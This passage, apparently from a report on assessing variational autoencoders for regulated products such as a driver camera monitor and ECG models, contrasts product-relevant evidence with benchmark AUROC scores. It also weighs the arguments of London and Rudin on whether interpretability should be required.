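| Recognition of unfamiliar inputs | Misses per episode and false alarms per hour, on hazards that played no part in tuning | An AUROC for two unrelated image collections |
| Useful estimates of uncertainty | Predicted variance compared with actual error, overall and in each condition | A variance displayed without any comparison with errors |

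Much of the research on VAEs falls into the right-hand column because it was done to compare methods, and benchmark scores are a sensible way to do that. But these scores are a problem when a manufacturer offers them as evidence about a product. For example, an AUROC of 0.99 for distinguishing images of clothing from images of digits can't be used to estimate how often a camera monitor will interrupt a driver.

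### Whether interpretability should be a requirement

If the camera monitor has passed its tests, an assessor may have no reason to ask what its latent variables mean. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it worked, before anyone understood how. On this view, regulators should demand careful validation for a specific use and should not reject an accurate system because nobody can explain it. Requiring interpretability could even do harm if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate model. In the ECG study by Patlatzoglou and colleagues, the most readable models were also the least accurate.

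Rudin (2019) takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, and that explanations added to a black box afterwards can mislead. The ECG results don't directly contradict this, because a raw recording is not a list of meaningful features, but they show that a VAE cannot always turn a recording into such features without losing accuracy.

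A stronger reply to London is that tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. An interpretable model can reveal a weakness before it causes harm in a new setting. From the ECG factors, for example, the Utrecht team saw that its model might partly be detecting acute heart attacks and so might do worse in screening. A test on hospital patients would not have raised that suspicion. The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a drug's chemistry stays the same while a manufacturer can retrain a model every few months.

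Interpreting a latent variable helps an assessor only if the interpretation is correct. A variable labelled "brightness" that actually mixes the effects of the lamp and the paint would give the assessor false confidence, which may be worse than no explanation. The evidence for the label must therefore meet the same standard as the evidence for the model's accuracy, and for most VAEs it does not yet.

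How much interpretability to require should depend on who acts on the output and how well tests can cover the conditions of use. For the camera monitor, test results matter far more than interpretability, because nobody can read a latent variable in the second before the car hands back control. Interpretability is mainly useful there to engineers investigating a failure. A doctor deciding whether to implant a pacemaker has time to weigh reasons and may have information about the patient that the model lacks. Article 13 allows for this distinction because it requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" rather than one kind of explanation for every system.
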